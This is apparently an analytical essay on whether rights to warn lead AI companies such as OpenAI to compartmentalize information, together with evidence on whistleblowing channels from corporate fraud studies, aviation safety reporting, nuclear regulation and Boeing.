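The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had introduced "tenting", its name for compartmentalization. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), only people on a project's approved list could see its code and data or take part in its conversations. OpenAI had used the system for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. McKay writes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only staff cleared for o1 could talk about it in shared parts of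 the office.

OpenAI's restrictions made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The person said the company had since begun giving more people access to the particular things they needed. That is a sensible correction, but a person's job is a poor guide to which hazards they might notice, so limiting access to what people need for their work would still prevent some warnings.

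Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, gave a similar account under his own name. Staff communicated almost entirely through the messaging service Slack, which the company divided into workspaces with different permissions. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company told its staff, according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos*. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* adds that the company guarded its revenue and spending figures especially closely.

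But OpenAI seems to have left a good deal of ordinary technical information open to its engineers while restricting access to a few important projects. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) also quotes French-Owen describing a "giant monorepo", a single store holding the code for many projects. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that anyone with access to this code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

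These accounts mostly concern code, algorithms and finances. They don't describe safety staff losing access to test results or launch decisions, the loss that would matter most for warnings. An engineer with access to most of OpenAI's code could still not have known that a test had gone badly.

### Spies, rivals and the letter

McKay dates the start of the changes to the summer of 2024, when the letter appeared. The timing fits Achiam's argument, but OpenAI had other reasons to restrict information then.

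Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about security after this breach, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. The report, published a month after the letter, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were already locking down their technical operations. Most of the letter's signatories came from OpenAI, so Anthropic had less reason to fear its own critics, yet it was doing much the same thing.

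The tightening sped up in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tenting does little to prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the answers that any customer can get, but it protects against theft by insiders. The Justice Department had charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said its changes were part of a wider investment in security and not a response to any particular incident.

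The information OpenAI restricted is better evidence of its motives than its executives' statements to a newspaper, since executives are unlikely to admit to hiding things from their own safety researchers. OpenAI locked away algorithms, code and model weights, which are what a spy or a rival would want. Someone preparing a safety warning would want test results, incident records and the reasons for a release. If fear of warnings had driven the policy, OpenAI would have had more reason to restrict those records first.

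OpenAI was also secretive before the letter. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at its office for a profile published in 2020 and found that the company's public ideals did not match how it operated in private, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). That was secrecy towards outsiders, though, and is little evidence of whether OpenAI restricted information among its employees.

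Some employees' warnings did push OpenAI towards restricting information, but by a different route from the one Achiam described, because these employees wanted the company to control its secrets more tightly. Reuters reported that staff had complained to top leaders and the board about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, and Aschenbrenner made the same complaint. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

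This reluctance weakens the objection as it applies to formal tents. Tents slow a company down, and if OpenAI was impatient enough to put them off for years despite the threat of foreign spies, a slightly higher chance of a public warning probably would not have changed its mind alone. But a manager can easily leave one safety researcher out of a meeting. Achiam was mainly describing that kind of informal exclusion, which could be common even if the press never reported it.

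The METR researcher complained that companies can withhold cooperation from critics, which is close to restricting information because of warning rights. But companies can react to criticism this way whether or not anyone has a right to publish secrets.

Disclosures also happen without a warning right. Executives told OpenAI's whole staff about the 2023 hack at a meeting that April, but told neither the public nor the FBI. In 2024 two people described the hack anonymously to the New York Times, although OpenAI had not accepted the fourth principle. A leak like this gives executives a good reason to tell fewer employees next time. It is the best support for Achiam's mechanism in OpenAI's history, but it was an ordinary leak rather than the use of a warning right.

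How much a right to warn encourages a company to restrict information depends on how many secrets leak anyway. Suppose each person who knows a secret already has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, through spying, carelessness or ordinary leaking, and a right to warn raises that to 0.6%. Cutting the number of people who know it from 400 to 40 then lowers the chance of exposure by 70 percentage points, compared with 68 without the right, so the right barely affects the decision. At a company with very few leaks, where the right raises each person's chance from 0.05% to 0.15%, the same cut lowers the chance of exposure by 39 points instead of 16, which would give executives a new reason to restrict access.

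OpenAI looks much more like the leaky company. In October 2026 it disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers, whom prosecutors charged with planting it. According to the court filing, the engineer had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The size and complexity of the shared code may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. In August OpenAI had reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. More restrictions on internal information are likely whatever lawmakers decide about whistleblowers.

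DeepSeek goes much further and reportedly makes employees hand over their passports, which The Decoder connects with wider fears of technology theft. Evidently, companies can have reasons to control their staff tightly even without a right to warn.

### Keeping secrets without losing warnings

As secrecy spreads, the case for protecting the people who remain informed grows stronger. Suppose only 40 people know about a project, and legal protection raises each person's chance of reporting a hazard from 2% to 4%. The chance of at least one report rises from 55% to 80%. With 400 people, the same protection barely changes that chance, because at least one report was already nearly certain.

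The calculation also gives a rough test of Achiam's objection. When each person's chance of reporting, *q*, is small, the chance of at least one report depends almost entirely on *n* × *q*. If a right to warn doubles *q*, a report becomes more likely overall unless the company responds by cutting *n* by more than half. The objection therefore succeeds only if the company reduces *n* by a larger factor than the right increases *q*. Which people lose access to the information matters as much as how many do.

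A company can also reduce public disclosures by fixing its own reporting process. In the earlier calculation, a process that failed a quarter of the time led to a disclosure in 25% of cases when 400 people knew. If it failed only one time in twenty, that figure would fall to 5%, compared with 14% if the company shrank the group to 40, and all 400 people would still be looking for hazards. A process this reliable needs somebody with the power to change a decision, so a better hotline alone would not be enough.

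Another remedy is to limit who may receive secrets. Mowshowitz suggested a regulator that could take information in confidence when a company's own procedure had failed. California's SB 53 already follows this pattern and does not protect public disclosure, so it avoids most of what Achiam objected to. Product staff might still resent a colleague whose report delayed their launch, but a safety team must be able to delay launches to be useful. A regulator that collects detailed accounts of AI companies' weaknesses would become a target for spies, so it would need security at least as good as the companies' own.

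Tenting, which limits information about a project to cleared staff, makes internal reporting harder. A compliance officer who isn't cleared for a project can't properly examine a concern about it, and an employee may reasonably wonder whether describing the project to that officer breaks the rules. Companies could solve this by clearing at least one compliance officer for every tented project before work starts and telling the project's staff who it is.

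The loss of anonymity is harder to fix. A report about a project known to 40 people comes from one of those 40, and its details may narrow the source to two or three. If this halves each person's chance of reporting, from 2% to 1%, the chance that at least one of them reports falls from 55% to 33%. The officer could pass on the substance without the details that identify the reporter, but executives who know the project may still guess who it was.

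Guaranteeing safety staff access to projects is the most direct answer to Achiam. A company could require every project above a certain level of risk to include several safety researchers, chosen by the head of safety, so that the product manager could not leave them out. Managers could still hold the real discussion elsewhere, so the researchers would also need access to the project's messages and test records. A few more people would then know each secret. Adding 20 safety staff, each with a 2% chance of publishing, to a group of 40 would raise the chance of a disclosure from 18% to 45%, which executives would find hard to accept. Adding five would raise it only to 26%, and would raise the chance of a report from 33% to 60%.

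Third-party evaluators can have a similar guarantee, such as METR's employee-like access at Anthropic. Its usefulness depends on how much an ordinary employee can see. At a company that restricts sensitive projects to small groups, an evaluator could have the same access as most of the staff and still know nothing about the most dangerous project. An access agreement should therefore list the closed projects it covers or guarantee access to all of them.

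Mowshowitz preferred to keep a penalty for publishing secrets. An employee who thought the danger was great enough would break the rule and accept the consequences. But he distinguished dismissal from harsher punishments, and thought it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people for sounding the alarm. A company could adopt a rule that it may dismiss someone who publishes a secret but will not sue for damages or touch their vested equity. Colleagues would know that anyone who broke their trust would leave, and that person would not face ruin. This still asks a lot of the employee. Most people who had to choose between money and speaking freely at OpenAI seem to have chosen the money.

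### Evidence that would settle it

The narrow wording of SB 53 may provide the best available test. Since January 2026, the law has given safety staff protection that most engineers at the same companies lack. The risk of leaks to spies and rivals gives a company the same reason to restrict both groups. If Achiam is right that warning rights lead companies to restrict information, covered employees should have lost more access to sensitive projects than comparable engineers since the law took effect.

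Suppose engineers and safety staff could each see 30% of a company's sensitive projects in 2025. If the engineers' share fell to 20% in 2026 and the safety staff's fell to 10%, the extra drop would be evidence for the objection that warning rights push companies to restrict information. It would not be proof, because companies also reorganised their safety teams that year, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn may have made managers warier for other reasons. If both shares fell to 20%, security would be the more likely explanation.

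Protecting people by job title also creates a bad incentive, because a manager who fears reports knows whom to keep information from. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover employees whatever their job, so replacing a safety researcher with an engineer would give the manager no legal advantage. If access records showed that companies were excluding covered staff, lawmakers could widen the protection instead of removing it.

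Researchers could examine whether managers circulated hazard reports or audit findings to fewer people after Congress protected whistleblowers in the nuclear industry in 1978 and at publicly traded companies in 2002. They would need some care in applying the results to AI, because a nuclear plant's design is much less of a commercial secret than a new training method.

Informal exclusion of safety staff would leave traces in calendars and messages, though not in access permissions. An evaluator with employee-level access could count how many launch meetings included a safety researcher, and how often the safety team heard about a launch only after executives had approved it. The evaluator could publish both figures every year without revealing anything about the products.

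## What reporting channels have achieved in other industries

Frontier AI companies publish almost no figures on how their reporting channels perform, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Much of it concerns fraud, because fraud leads to lawsuits and settlements that researchers can count.

### Busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits

American professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined whether frequent internal reports are a bad sign by comparing how heavily more than 900 public companies used their internal hotlines with the lawsuits those companies later faced. They summarised the results in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). The study drew on nearly two million reports on subjects including harassment, theft, accounting and workplace safety, according to Pelletier's *Whistleblower Hotlines* (2019).

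One study found that companies with busier hotlines had less legal trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly active one, was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% less in settlements the following year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. If heavy use had mainly reflected serious problems, the busy companies should have had more lawsuits. The study also found no evidence that regulators received more reports about them.

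Good management could explain much of the association between busy hotlines and fewer lawsuits. Companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, and so did companies whose accounts showed more signs of manipulation. The finding still gives executives a reason not to panic when reports rise. If an AI company publishes a better policy and its safety reports double, its staff have probably become more willing to speak up, and its models may be no more dangerous than before.

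### Employees who expose fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought each fraud to light. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than the employee Sherron Watkins.

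In 152 of the cases, someone other than the company's management or board exposed the fraud. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%, although detecting fraud is much closer to their job. The researchers attribute this to employees coming across the evidence in their normal work, while outsiders have to look for it.

Of the 17 employees whose names became public, 14 (82%) said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities for speaking up. That percentage is uncertain because the sample is small and the employees were describing their own treatment. Many others hid their identity. The researchers give their share as 45% in one place and 37% in another, and the lower figure fits better with a total of 27 employee cases.

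The study found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act led more employees to come forward. Its data end only two years after the Act, too soon for a firm conclusion, but the result is a reason to doubt that a ban on retaliation is enough. The study also covered only frauds that came to light, so it would miss any that employees stopped early by telling their managers.

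### Paying for information

Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting more than legal protection does. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues on the government's behalf over fraud against it can keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Health care companies receive a lot of public money, so their staff can often use the Act. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry and 14% elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found that neither industry regulation in general nor having fewer layers of management explained the gap.

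*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides the best evidence on rewards. It analyzes 5,138 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals courts made rulings that raised the likely payment to whistleblowers in their regions, so the paper compares those regions with the rest of the country before and after each ruling. Higher rewards brought 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the lawsuits 36.5% longer, and a slightly larger share ended in a settlement. Whistleblowers were no less likely to have told their company first.

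The researchers then followed up to 1,168 of the people who sued and compared them with colleagues of similar age and position. One to ten years later, their incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The average reward they could expect, counting those who won nothing, was about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of that lost income. But the researchers inferred income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so they could easily have missed a bad year or a stalled career.

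The lawsuits describe harsher treatment. More than a third of the employees said their company had fired them, and only 21% reported no retaliation. By their accounts, companies opened an internal investigation in 6% of cases. Employees satisfied with the company's response would have had little reason to sue, so this figure doesn't measure how companies treat reports in general.

Rewards may also deter wrongdoing before anyone reports it. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes research by Berger and Lee that used a score estimating the probability of accounting fraud. Among companies that state whistleblower laws had not covered, the score fell by up to 22% after a federal reward programme began.

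### Complaints that nobody can trace

Rewards compensate people for retaliation. Another approach is to make retaliation pointless. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2018), by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, sets out the theory. In its model, an employee can see whether a manager is misbehaving and can complain to a principal, such as a board. If the board steps in whenever the employee complains and never otherwise, the manager can tell from an intervention that the employee complained. The manager can then threaten the employee in advance, and the employee stays silent.

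The remedy is for the board to sometimes act when nobody has complained, as the board committee in the earlier example did when it also requested random test results. A simple version is to ask every employee a yes-or-no question and have a computer randomly change some "no" answers to "yes" and leave every "yes" unchanged.

Suppose a company asks 100 testers whether a manager has pressed them to soften a test result, and five answer yes. A computer then changes 20% of the other 95 answers to yes, so 19 people who said no are also recorded as complainants. A manager who obtained the records would see 24 names, and the chance that any one of them had really complained would be about 21%. Punishing everyone on the list would hurt 19 people who had not complained. It would also weaken the threat, because testers who answered no would still have a one-in-five chance of being punished.

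The board can still estimate how common the problem is without knowing who actually complained. If *R* is the recorded share of complaints and *π* is the share of "no" answers that the computer changes, the true share is (*R* − *π*)/(1 − *π*), here (0.24 − 0.20)/0.80, or 5%.

### The test in Bangladesh

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2022), Boudreau, Chassang, González-Torres and Heath tried this method with workers at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They questioned some workers directly and told others that the system would automatically record one in five answers as "yes". The researchers fixed the number of changed answers within small groups, which removed much of the random error from the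 estimates.

The final sample was 2,245 workers. J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh* gives the results.

| Complaint | Asked directly | Increase with random recording |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points |

Reports of physical and sexual harassment nearly quadrupled, while reports of threats rose by almost half. The method increased reporting most for the problems that workers had reported least when asked directly. Interviewers also tried chatting with workers to build trust and leaving out questions about their team, but neither had a clear effect on its own. Fear of exposure apparently discouraged these workers from reporting more than dislike of the interviewer did.

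Among teams where one worker reported threats, only 17% had a second who did, according to VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023). A company that waits for a second report before acting would miss most cases.

The researchers had no independent record of the harassment, so they assumed that nobody invented a complaint. The workers were also promised strong confidentiality in a research survey, and might answer differently if each "yes" had consequences for a supervisor. The researchers accept that a company can't dismiss a manager based on a record that a computer may have created. It can send the manager for training or look more closely at the manager's yearly review.

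### Aviation reports without names

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System separates the agency that receives reports of mistakes from the agency that can punish them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports, including on their own errors.

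The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA staff handle reports. They first check whether a report describes a crime or an accident, and pass any that do to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. For all other reports, they can contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and send it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. They also delete other details that could identify anyone involved. If a hazard is urgent, they remove the names and alert the FAA promptly.

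The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and the receipt can protect them if the agency learns of a violation in some other way. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported it to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a reason to report it quickly.

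NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. These figures show that people trust the system, but they don't measure how many accidents it has prevented. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so each one is a lead for someone else to investigate. NASA's own engineers got a similar system after the Challenger disaster.

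### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has one set of procedures for its own staff and another for plant workers.

An engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagrees with a draft decision can put the objection in writing, and it goes with the draft to the official who signs it. The engineer can also file a "differing professional opinion" against a decision already in force. A small panel of people who did not work on the decision reviews the opinion, and the engineer can propose one of its members. A senior manager then rules in writing. The engineer can appeal to the head of the agency's staff and ask the agency to publish the file.

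Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that it should close until its operator proved the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed and he lost his appeal, but his objection reached the top of the agency unfiltered, and outsiders could later read both sides. At Thiokol, by contrast, the engineers' objections never got past the managers on the telephone call. An AI company could copy the first step with almost no extra work by attaching any written objection from its testers to the release document. The executive would then see "4 in 20" and "we ran out of time" in the tester's own words.

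Nuclear plant workers can take a concern to their employer, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hotline or the inspectors the agency stations at every plant. A board of NRC officials decides whether to inspect, open an investigation or ask the operator to look into it. The board is supposed to avoid asking the operator if that could expose the worker. The agency writes to the worker with the result. If the employer retaliates, the worker can seek compensation through the Department of Labor, and the NRC can separately fine the operator.

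The NRC also treats employees' fear of speaking up as a safety problem. In 2016 it sent the Tennessee Valley Authority a public letter about a "chilled work environment" at its Watts Bar plant, where staff had become reluctant to raise concerns, and demanded a plan to correct it. The NRC did not first have to prove that any particular warning had been ignored.

### Boeing

Boeing had reporting channels and a strong regulator, but two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, but the company kept the design.

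Some Boeing employees check designs on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays their salaries, so they have the same reasons to keep quiet as their coworkers. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39% of respondents perceived possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory near Seattle, wrote to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018 that exhausted workers were making mistakes, and recommended stopping the production line. Boeing kept it running. After the first 737 MAX crash he wrote to the chief executive, and in February 2019, weeks before the second crash, he wrote to the board.

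Investigators did not trace the crashes to the factory, so acting on Pierson's letters might not have prevented them. His general concern about the quality of work there looks better founded since January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that four bolts meant to hold the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

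Congress explicitly extended aviation whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff in 2020, but complaints of retaliation continued. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that the company had sidelined and threatened him for raising concerns about the 787 aircraft. Boeing defended the aircraft's safety and said it prohibited retaliation. Two months earlier, an expert panel convened by the FAA had reported that Boeing's reporting systems confused staff and that its arrangements still allowed for retaliation against employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

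Boeing said that reports through its internal channel rose more than fivefold in early 2024, after an accident that made the news. The increase probably came from more employees thinking that somebody would listen, rather than from a fivefold rise in problems. This suggests that the channel had been missing many concerns before.

### False alarms

Many reports turn out to be wrong or impossible to prove. Dey and colleagues found that less than 30% of the False Claims Act lawsuits they studied ended in a settlement. An earlier version of their study, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2019), suggested this might be because rewards attract many meritless claims. By 2021 they had found that higher rewards brought cases that settled slightly more often, which is evidence against that explanation. Some employees whose lawsuits failed may also have been right but lacked documents.

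Internal reports are substantiated somewhat more often. NAVEX, which runs Anthropic's anonymous reporting line, has reported in recent years that its typical client substantiates a little under half of the reports it investigates. These reports range from expenses fraud to bullying, and a prediction that a model will prove dangerous is harder to confirm than a false expense claim.

Checking reports that turn out to be unsubstantiated need not take much staff time. Suppose an AI company receives 40 safety reports a year, substantiates 18 and spends 30 hours on each of the other 22. That is 660 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. The burden is much greater if the company delays a release whenever a report arrives, before anyone has checked it. A company can avoid most of that burden by having someone examine each report within days, but OpenAI's policy does not include that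 commitment.

False alarms are a bigger burden for the government. The Justice Department joins only about a quarter of False Claims Act lawsuits, but it has to investigate all of them, and most stay secret for around two years while it does. Random recording deliberately adds false alarms. In the earlier example, the computer generates 19 of the 24 complaints, so the company must choose a response that is fair to innocent managers, such as a routine review of their test records.

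### A few companies with small teams

Anonymity is much harder to provide at an AI company than in aviation. NASA can protect pilots by removing their names because thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but removing names would not hide a tester on a team of three. A shared service for six companies might withhold the company's name as well, but executives would still recognise their own company's result.

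Random recording has the same problem. If the computer changes 20% of "no" answers, a team of three with no complaints will still show at least one about 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). If a board thinks there is a 5% chance that something is wrong in the team and that someone there would say so, a recorded complaint raises that chance to only about 10%. The method could work for a yearly question to hundreds of staff, but a board could learn little from it about one team. A "yes" also contains no details, and a useful warning about a model has to identify the test.

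Cash rewards are also a poor fit for AI companies. They are a share of the money recovered, and a dangerous model that has not yet caused harm may leave no money to recover. They are also small compared with the equity at stake. The expected $140,000 would have replaced 7% of the roughly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo thought he was giving up at OpenAI. California's largest fine for breaking a safety framework is $1 million, and a 30% share of that would be $300,000. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees with larger stock option holdings were more likely to expose fraud, though their threshold for a large holding averaged only $6,699 per employee. Protecting the equity AI employees already have probably matters more than offering them a reward.

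The aviation waiver fits AI companies better, provided the employer grants it instead of the regulator. A company could promise not to punish a first, accidental breach of its information rules if the employee reports it within ten days. Jasmine Wang would have qualified by her own account of the email she opened at OpenAI and reported within minutes. OpenAI's claim that she had broken its rules more than once would have disqualified her, but the company would have had to identify the earlier breach.

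The nuclear procedures depend most on the regulator's power. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. The FTC received Shane Jones's complaint about Microsoft's image generator. It keeps informants' names confidential but has no programme for paying them, according to a comparison of agencies by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. The European AI Office has stronger powers over AI companies but no inspectors permanently based in them. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research come closest to the NRC's resident inspectors, but OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, whereas a nuclear operator can't choose which workers an inspector meets or tell the inspector to leave.
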